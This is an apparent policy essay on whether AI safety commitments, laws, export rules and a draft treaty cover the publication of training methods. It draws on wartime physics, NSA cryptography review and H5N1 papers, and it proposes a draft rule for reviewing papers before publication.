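Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a few more joined later. They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to tell the public how they were carrying this out, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. That exception is the part of the commitments closest to research publication, and it allows companies to withhold information but does not require them to.

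California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and assess the risks of using their models internally, but they may redact trade secrets from what they publish. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, goes further. Signatories agree to develop, sell or use their most powerful models only if they judge the risks acceptable. They also document their training methods for regulators, who keep the details confidential.

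Both documents therefore treat a training method as property that the law should protect. That protection keeps the method secret for as long as the owner wants, but neither document gives anyone a reason to object if the owner publishes it.

The size thresholds leave out many publishers as well. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot AI used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, a little over half the EU threshold and about 6% of California's. Moonshot's later models may have used more. But a useful training method can come from someone who has never trained a model near either threshold.

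In September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." None of these terms concerns research papers, and the accord probably contains no rule about them.

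The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the same month, is much stricter. According to Reason magazine, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Its main prohibitions apply to systems rather than papers, but a court might still have to decide whether someone who published detailed instructions for building a banned system had helped to build it.

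### Why export rules exempt published research

American export rules come closer than any other existing law to controlling knowledge. The Commerce Department can require a licence for sending certain technology abroad, and "technology" includes information needed to develop or make a controlled product. An engineer may also need a licence to explain such information to a foreign colleague inside the United States.

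The rules do not apply to published information. Information counts as published if a company makes it available to the public without restricting further distribution, for example in a journal, at an open conference or on a website. A related exemption covers fundamental research, meaning work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily share widely and have not agreed to keep secret.

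If any technique is controlled, an American lab may need a licence to send it privately to a company in Beijing, but not to publish it openly. The exemption for published work goes back to a Cold War compromise. In 1985 President Reagan directed the government to leave fundamental research unrestricted as far as possible, and to classify work that it needed to keep secret. This made sense for university physics, where the government paid for most of the sensitive work and could classify it. It fits less well now that private companies do most frontier AI research with their own money.

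The exemption has survived attempts to tighten controls on AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule did not cover weights that anyone could download, and the Trump administration announced in May that it would withdraw it. The three export bills that Amodei supported in November 2026 cover chips and chipmaking equipment, not methods.

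### A draft treaty that would restrict the research itself

In November 2025 MIRI published a draft international agreement that would restrict research as well as training. Governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of what DeepSeek used for V3, and monitor smaller ones. They would also ban research that makes training more efficient, such as work on better architectures and optimisers, and research on training across scattered computers that inspectors could not find. The ban would cover developing an optimiser like Muon as well as publishing it.

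The ban follows from the formula E = A × C. A treaty that limits only physical computation (C) leaves efficiency (A) free to grow. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a run at the legal limit in two years would be worth 10²⁶ operations with today's methods, a hundred times the intended ceiling. Without control over research, governments would have to keep lowering the limit. No government has adopted the draft, and policing what scientists work on would be far more intrusive than counting chips. But a plan meant to hold capabilities still has to cover research as well as computation.

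### The pacing measures of autumn 2026

The recent campaign to slow AI started with *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the United States to support an international effort to build the tools needed to pace automated AI development. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki, Kaplan, Sutskever and Schulman, several of whom worked on the methods described earlier. The statement refers to existing work on monitoring model releases but does not mention papers, and it does not commit the signatories to anything.

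Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps in September:

1. Companies give outside evaluators access like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei added that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress. Only his second step could cover publication, because a good paper speeds up progress at every company that reads it, though he did not make that connection.

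His second essay, on 30 November, proposed legislation and announced what Anthropic was already doing. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, lists the main actions. The company had:

- delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready
- paused the general release of new frontier models
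- pushed back the full internal deployment of one of them
- promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors

*Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 engineers to safety work and replace outside software with its own code, to make its weights harder to steal. OpenAI's leaders wrote the same day that they had taken a similar step with their next flagship model. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) quotes Amodei's main reasons for the delay, which were the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment.

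None of the reported measures restricts publishing papers. In the essay's opening, Amodei mentions publishing as part of the remedy, since other companies can adopt safety techniques "once published". The benefit is less clear when the technique also improves the product, as RLHF did.

The 14-day wait restricts the use of a model but doesn't cover the ideas behind it. Anthropic's researchers know which changes worked on the day training ends. They can use those changes in the next run at once, with help from older models, and the rule doesn't stop them from publishing the changes. Pausing release holds back more than pausing publication would, since rivals usually learn more from a model than from a paper.

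The pacing campaign has led to more publication. Pachocki released OpenAI's loss figures as a step towards a "shared scientific basis for future pacing efforts", and Anthropic followed with its own. Don't Worry About the Vase thanked OpenAI for sharing its figures despite the real disadvantage to itself. Cotra and Denain set out what further data would help outsiders interpret the curve. Governments can't limit the pace of AI without measuring it, so some disclosure is unavoidable.

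### What each instrument covers

The table shows whether each instrument limits what a developer may do at each stage. "Conditions" means the developer must first meet a safety requirement.

| Instrument | Training | Internal use | Release | Publishing methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 statement | No limit yet, only a plan for one | No | Caution about demonstrations | Yes, "generally", for capabilities work |
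| Anthropic's scaling policy, from February 2026 | No promise to pause alone | Risk assessment | Conditions | No |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, 2025 | Conditions at the highest level | Conditions at the highest level | Conditions | No |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, 2025 | Monitoring and security | Conditions for some large deployments | Conditions | No |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Conditions | Partly | Conditions | No |
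| California's SB 53 | Only what the company's own framework requires | Assessment and reporting | Reporting | No |
| EU code of practice | Conditions | Conditions | Conditions | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Audits and controls | Audits and controls | Audits and controls | None reported |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, proposed | Pause and ban | Ban on listed systems | Ban on listed systems | None reported |
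| US export rules | No | No | Licences for some exports | Exempt |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Cap on computation | Monitoring | Monitoring | Bans much of the research |
| Anthropic's measures, November 2026 | Delay of at least six weeks | 14-day wait for capabilities research | Pause | None reported |

Only the first row and the MIRI draft cover research on capabilities. The first row is one company's statement of its practice, and the MIRI draft is a nonprofit's proposal.

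### Does the gap matter if the labs publish little?

Whether promises and laws on restraint cover research publication makes little difference today for the leading American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have published almost nothing about training their main models since 2023, so a ban on such publication would have little effect. The measures they have taken apply to things they would otherwise have done.

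The gap could still undo a good part of the restraint if a company's habits changed. At tenfold annual growth in effective compute, a six-week delay is worth a compute multiplier of

10^(42/365) ≈ 1.3

and the 14-day wait is worth about 1.09. A lab that delayed its own training for six weeks and published a method that gave its rivals 30% more effective compute would have moved them forward by about as much as it held itself back. Muon, with a multiplier of about 1.9, was worth more than twice as much time. The cancellation would be complete only if the rivals were close behind and would not soon have found the method themselves.

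The restraint is even smaller when measured by its effect on dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that Anthropic's pretraining delay would postpone them by a median of only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime, though he thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the effect. He estimates that a 14-day wait kept up throughout the period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends to lawmakers would delay it by about two months. He stresses that these figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, even a modest published improvement could speed up dangerous capabilities by more than the pretraining delay slows them.

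Secrecy also depends on commercial interests, which can shift. Companies have tended to share more when they fall behind, as OpenAI and Meta did by releasing model weights. The rules that now delay papers are also not tied to model releases. Google DeepMind's embargo on strategic papers lasts six months. If the company held a model back for longer than that on safety grounds, the paper on how it made the model could come out first, and its safety framework would not prevent this.

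A binding law would make the gap less important in one way. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) lists a speed limit on self-improving AI and pacing of the frontier among the principles Amodei wants Congress to adopt. If every American developer had to meet the same conditions before training past a certain level, a published method could help a rival reach that level sooner, but the rival could not legally pass it without meeting the conditions. Under voluntary promises, a rival that reads the paper may not have promised anything.

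Many of the people who publish most are in that position. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did not sign the Seoul commitments, and they describe their algorithms more fully than any leading American lab. Zhipu AI did sign, and its detailed reports on its models are consistent with the commitments. Meta declined to sign the European code. Researchers who leave a company are no longer bound by its safety policy, although a contract may still protect its trade secrets. University scientists and independent programmers have made no promises. Of the instruments in the table, only MIRI's draft would have covered the inventors of Muon.

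## What would a restraint condition that covered publication look like?

A developer that promises to hold back a model could also promise to hold back the method behind it. The clause would have to specify which results need review, who reviews them and what the reviewers may do. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested risk assessments before publication in especially sensitive areas, and *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) noted that biotechnology and computer security already had procedures for restricting harmful research. Physicists, cryptographers and virologists have tried something similar, with very different results.

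### What other fields achieved

In March 1939 Leo Szilard and other refugee physicists in the United States tried to keep research on chain reactions from Germany. As Weart (1976) recounts in *Scientists with a secret*, they asked physicists to keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing the papers. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Leading American and British physicists agreed, but Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris refused. Its members doubted that everyone would keep quiet, and a news release had wrongly implied that an American team had already made the French team's discovery. In April Joliot's team published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases, which led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

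The Americans tried again in 1940. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, set up a committee, and journal editors sent it papers they were unsure about. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official account of the bomb project, calls the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", although it was voluntary. Breit planned to publish the papers later with their original dates, so that authors would get the credit. APS News (2024) describes letters from the 1940s in which three leading physicists debated when to publish them.

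That spring the physicists withheld Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. German scientists measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war. But in June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium because they had not seen its connection with fission. Spies later passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*.

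Breit's committee had advantages that an AI committee would lack. Nearly all important American physics papers went through one editor's office, and few laboratories could do the experiments. AI researchers can post a paper online without asking anyone.

Cryptography provides a peacetime example of restraint on publication. In the late 1970s, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried about university research on encryption. The government had ordered one professor, George Davida, to keep his invention secret or face prison, then withdrew the order after protests. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the compromise that followed. Authors could send a paper to the NSA when they sent it to a journal, and the agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted.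 An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser, but both taking part and complying were voluntary.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which it resolved with the authors. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) found that the agency had requested few changes since 1980 and had apparently not discouraged research in any lasting way. There is also little sign that the reviews kept much secret. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that a consultant sent one disputed Xerox paper to more than 8,000 computer sites. The NSA itself worried about a "blockbuster" paper slipping through.

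Wallerstein warned against assuming that the system would suit other fields, because cryptography then had a few dozen researchers and fewer than 100 papers a year. AI is far larger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft described earlier, estimates that the top AI companies have a research staff of about 5,000 and that about 70,000 people attend the main conferences.

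In late 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, reviewed two papers on mutations that let H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. It recommended that the journals leave out details that would help someone make such a virus. According to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*, *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle, provided that the government set up a mechanism for sharing those details with people who needed them. In March 2012, the board still described a secure way of doing this as a "critical need".

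By then the NSABB had reversed its advice. In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), it unanimously supported full publication of one revised paper and voted 12 to 6 to recommend publishing the other's data and methods after some clarification. The six dissenters thought the second paper could soon help someone misuse the research. The government accepted the majority's advice in April, The Scientist reported. The board also concluded that reviewers need to catch such problems early in the research, long before a manuscript is ready. An earlier expert panel had considered this kind of work, but one member said that concerns about misuse "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

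### What should trigger a review?

The most objective trigger is a method's compute multiplier, and a drafter can set the threshold according to the restraint it is meant to protect. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a six-week training delay is equivalent to a multiplier of about 1.3, so publishing a method at least that good could cancel the delay for a close rival.

But a lab can get almost any multiplier it wants by choosing the size of the test and the measure of success. Small gains can also compound without any single paper triggering a review. Five papers with a multiplier of 1.25 each would together give 1.25⁵ ≈ 3.1 if the gains were independent. Real gains overlap, so the total would be lower, though probably still well above 1.3.

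A drafter also can't just watch the labs with the most chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed no more than about 10²¹ operations to produce around half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

A rule could instead cover any new training approach, whatever its measured gain. This would catch early work whose value nobody can yet measure, such as the transformer in 2017, but reviewers would have to judge what counts as new. The MIRI draft is vaguer. It restricts methods that would "dramatically reduce" the computation needed to develop general-purpose AI, and leaves an international body to interpret the phrase.

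The broadest trigger would be any result showing that something is feasible. This fits the evidence well, since the news of o1 helped strong rivals more than a recipe would have. But it is the hardest trigger to defend, because it would stop companies from telling the public what their systems can do. It would also achieve nothing if the company sold the product anyway.

### Who decides, and what can they do?

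If labs review their own papers, outsiders can't tell whether a paper was withheld out of caution or for commercial reasons. A government agency has more authority, but it also has its own interests. Davida refused to sign the cryptography compromise partly because he feared that voluntary review would become compulsory.

A panel shared by several labs would have one advantage over both. If some of the labs had the same method and each was about to publish only because it expected the others to, the panel would see all their papers and could ask them all to wait. But it would hold every lab's best unpublished ideas, which would make it an obvious target for spies.

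The panel's choice of remedy should depend on the kind of paper.

| Remedy | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Delay for a fixed period | Improvements that rivals would soon find anyway | Rare discoveries, which it only postpones |
| Publish the idea without settings, code or failed attempts | Complicated recipes | Ideas that fit in a sentence |
| Share with approved researchers | Work that outsiders need to check for safety | Fields with no secure channel, as with H5N1 |
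| No publication | Methods that few others could find | Methods that staff carry to rivals or that products reveal |

The last remedy is hardest on researchers. Szilard recognized this in 1939 and suggested extra pay for young physicists who gave up publishing. AI companies already pay their researchers well to keep their work secret, but universities could not afford to.

### How could a rule exempt safety findings?

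If a publication rule exempts everything labelled safety research, labs will relabel their methods to qualify. Even sincere safety work can improve products, as RLHF did. But a rule with no exemptions will delay warnings about dangerous models.

The exemption would work better if it depended on what a paper contains. Labs could immediately publish evidence that a model misbehaves, the tests that revealed it, ways of monitoring AI agents and measurements of how fast AI is improving. If a paper also described a new training method, the lab could publish the finding first and submit the method for review separately. Reviews of safety training methods could have a shorter deadline, and reviewers could be required to justify any delay.

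### How could anyone check compliance?

A ban on publishing is easier to police than a ban on research, because anyone can see a breach. Inspectors for the International Atomic Energy Agency already search open scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. But nobody can recall a paper once others have downloaded it, so a rule has to take effect before publication.

Scher lists 28 ways to verify limits on AI research, and several would suit a condition that covered publication. Labs could register their research plans in advance, which would make it hard to claim later that a breach was an accident. Five or more employees from different divisions could sign regular statements that their lab had complied. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does by giving them 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects.

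Inspectors would struggle most with a lab that understated its multipliers. An AI system could compare the lab's training code with its submissions and report only the mismatches, so inspectors would not need to read the code. Scher cautions that such a system would have to withstand attempts to fool it, and that governments could misuse some of these tools for surveillance or to suppress legitimate research.

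### One draft rule, applied to five papers

The following rule combines these choices. Its 60-day limit comes from a condition that the US National Science Foundation put on a cryptography grant in 1980, and the make-up of its panel comes from the NSA appeals committee.

1. A lab that has promised to delay or limit its models must submit a paper, code or talk for review if it describes a method with a compute multiplier of 1.3 or more, describes a training approach that nobody has published, or shows for the first time that an important capability is achievable.
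2. A panel with two members chosen by the labs and three by a public body decides within 60 days. If it misses the deadline, the lab may publish.
3. The panel may approve the work, remove details, limit who sees it, or delay it for six months, renewable once. Any restriction ends when someone else publishes the same method.
4. While the panel restricts a method, the lab may not use it in its largest training runs.
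5. Safety findings and measurements of progress are exempt, once the lab has removed any training method that would itself need review.

The table assumes that the rule applied to every publisher and that the interpretability paper is a typical one, such as a study of what happens inside a model when it writes something false.

| Paper | Trigger | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's compute-optimal scaling paper, 2022 | A multiplier of two to four | Six-month delay |
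| OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, 2022 | Depends on the measure | Approval, perhaps without the advice on labelling |
| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | About tenfold on mathematics and science, and the first full recipe | Fewer details or a short delay |
| Interpretability paper | None | Immediate publication |
| OpenAI's loss curve, 2026 | Feasibility, but exempt as a measurement | Immediate publication |

The rule would have had the clearest effect on the scaling paper. The panel could not have removed the details, because the main finding was a single sentence about model size and data. If other developers would have needed another year to find the mistake in OpenAI's earlier advice, the paper saved them 12 months, and a six-month delay would have cut that to six. But during the delay, clause 4 would have made DeepMind train its largest models with a split between model size and data that it knew was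 wasteful. Reviewers in 2020 would probably have held back OpenAI's paper too, although its advice turned out to slow its readers down.

The panel's assessment of InstructGPT would depend on which measure it used. Judged by people's preferences, the method had a compute multiplier above 100, but it made the model worse on some academic tests. Since OpenAI had already published the central idea, the panel should have approved the paper. The rule would not have stopped OpenAI from launching ChatGPT, which did far more than the paper to start a race.

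DeepSeek had made no promise to restrain itself, so the rule would not have covered R1. Even if it had, the panel would have had to decide whether Moonshot AI, which published similar results in the same week with a different algorithm, had used "the same method". Cutting the recipe from the paper would also have been pointless while DeepSeek released the weights, because other developers could train their models on R1's answers. A rule on publishing papers therefore needs a matching rule on releasing weights.

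The interpretability paper passes because nobody has measured any efficiency gain from it. This is the right result for nearly all such papers, but the rule would miss a rare one that later led to a better architecture, since the panel would have no multiplier to judge it by.

The loss curve triggers the feasibility test because rivals could see from it that pretraining was still worth the money. But the exemption is the better choice, since governments can't pace AI development without measuring it. If a panel had compromised by allowing only one figure a year, outsiders could not have dated the change in OpenAI's progress to early 2026, which was the most useful thing they learned.

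### Would restraint by a few labs achieve anything?

The French physicists objected in 1939 that others would publish anyway. Suppose one lab keeps a method secret while three other teams are looking for it and would publish it. Each team would take 12 months on average, working independently and with the same chance of success every month. The lab's silence would then delay publication by an average of 12/3 = 4 months. If two of the other teams also agreed to keep quiet, the average delay would be 12 months.

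One lab's promise thus has some value, but most of the benefit comes when the last few labs join. The labs could agree to be bound only once enough of their competitors had accepted the rule. They still could not bind researchers who never signed, and clause 3 accounts for this by ending a restriction once the method is public.

Critics can also say that secrecy entrenches the leaders, who keep using what they hide. Clause 4 is meant to answer this. A lab that thinks a method is too dangerous to share should be willing to go without it for a while, and a lab that only wants to protect a trade secret would rather not submit the method. The answer is incomplete, because the leaders would keep all their older secrets and smaller developers would have fewer new papers to learn from. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites a model of technological races in which a large lead makes the leader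 safer, because it can spend more on safety. Whether that safety benefit outweighs the concentration of power depends on who leads and how they use their lead.

### Would researchers and courts accept it?

The best-known survey of AI researchers on this question dates from autumn 2019, before GPT-3. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) questioned 524 researchers for *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and 59% agreed that institutions should review work before publication. The question described this review as a serious discussion of the ethics of publishing and gave nobody a veto. Asked what researchers must share every time, 84% chose a high-level description of the methods and only 22% the trained model. Most would therefore have accepted a discussion before publication, but not a rule that kept the central idea secret. Only 17% of the people contacted answered any of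 the survey, and opinions may have changed a good deal since ChatGPT.

Universities have resisted even mild conditions. MIT objected to the wording of the 60-day grant clause and negotiated a different version. A 1982 review by the National Academy of Sciences concluded that "security through secrecy" would eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

A compulsory rule would face stronger legal objections than a voluntary promise, since a company may choose not to publish. US law treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person does not work for a government. In 1979 the government used this doctrine to win a temporary court ban that stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, although the article drew on public sources. The government dropped the case after a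 newspaper published similar information. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech. A government would find it even harder to defend a ban on a paper about optimisers, because such a paper does no direct harm.

Secret methods are also hard to audit. Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness lets outsiders see what labs are working on and hold them to account. A rule could preserve some of this by requiring labs to file every restricted paper in full with the panel, which would publish the title, the reason for the restriction and its end date. Outside evaluators could read the paper under a duty of confidence. The public would then know how much the labs were withholding, which it does not know now about any leading closed developer.
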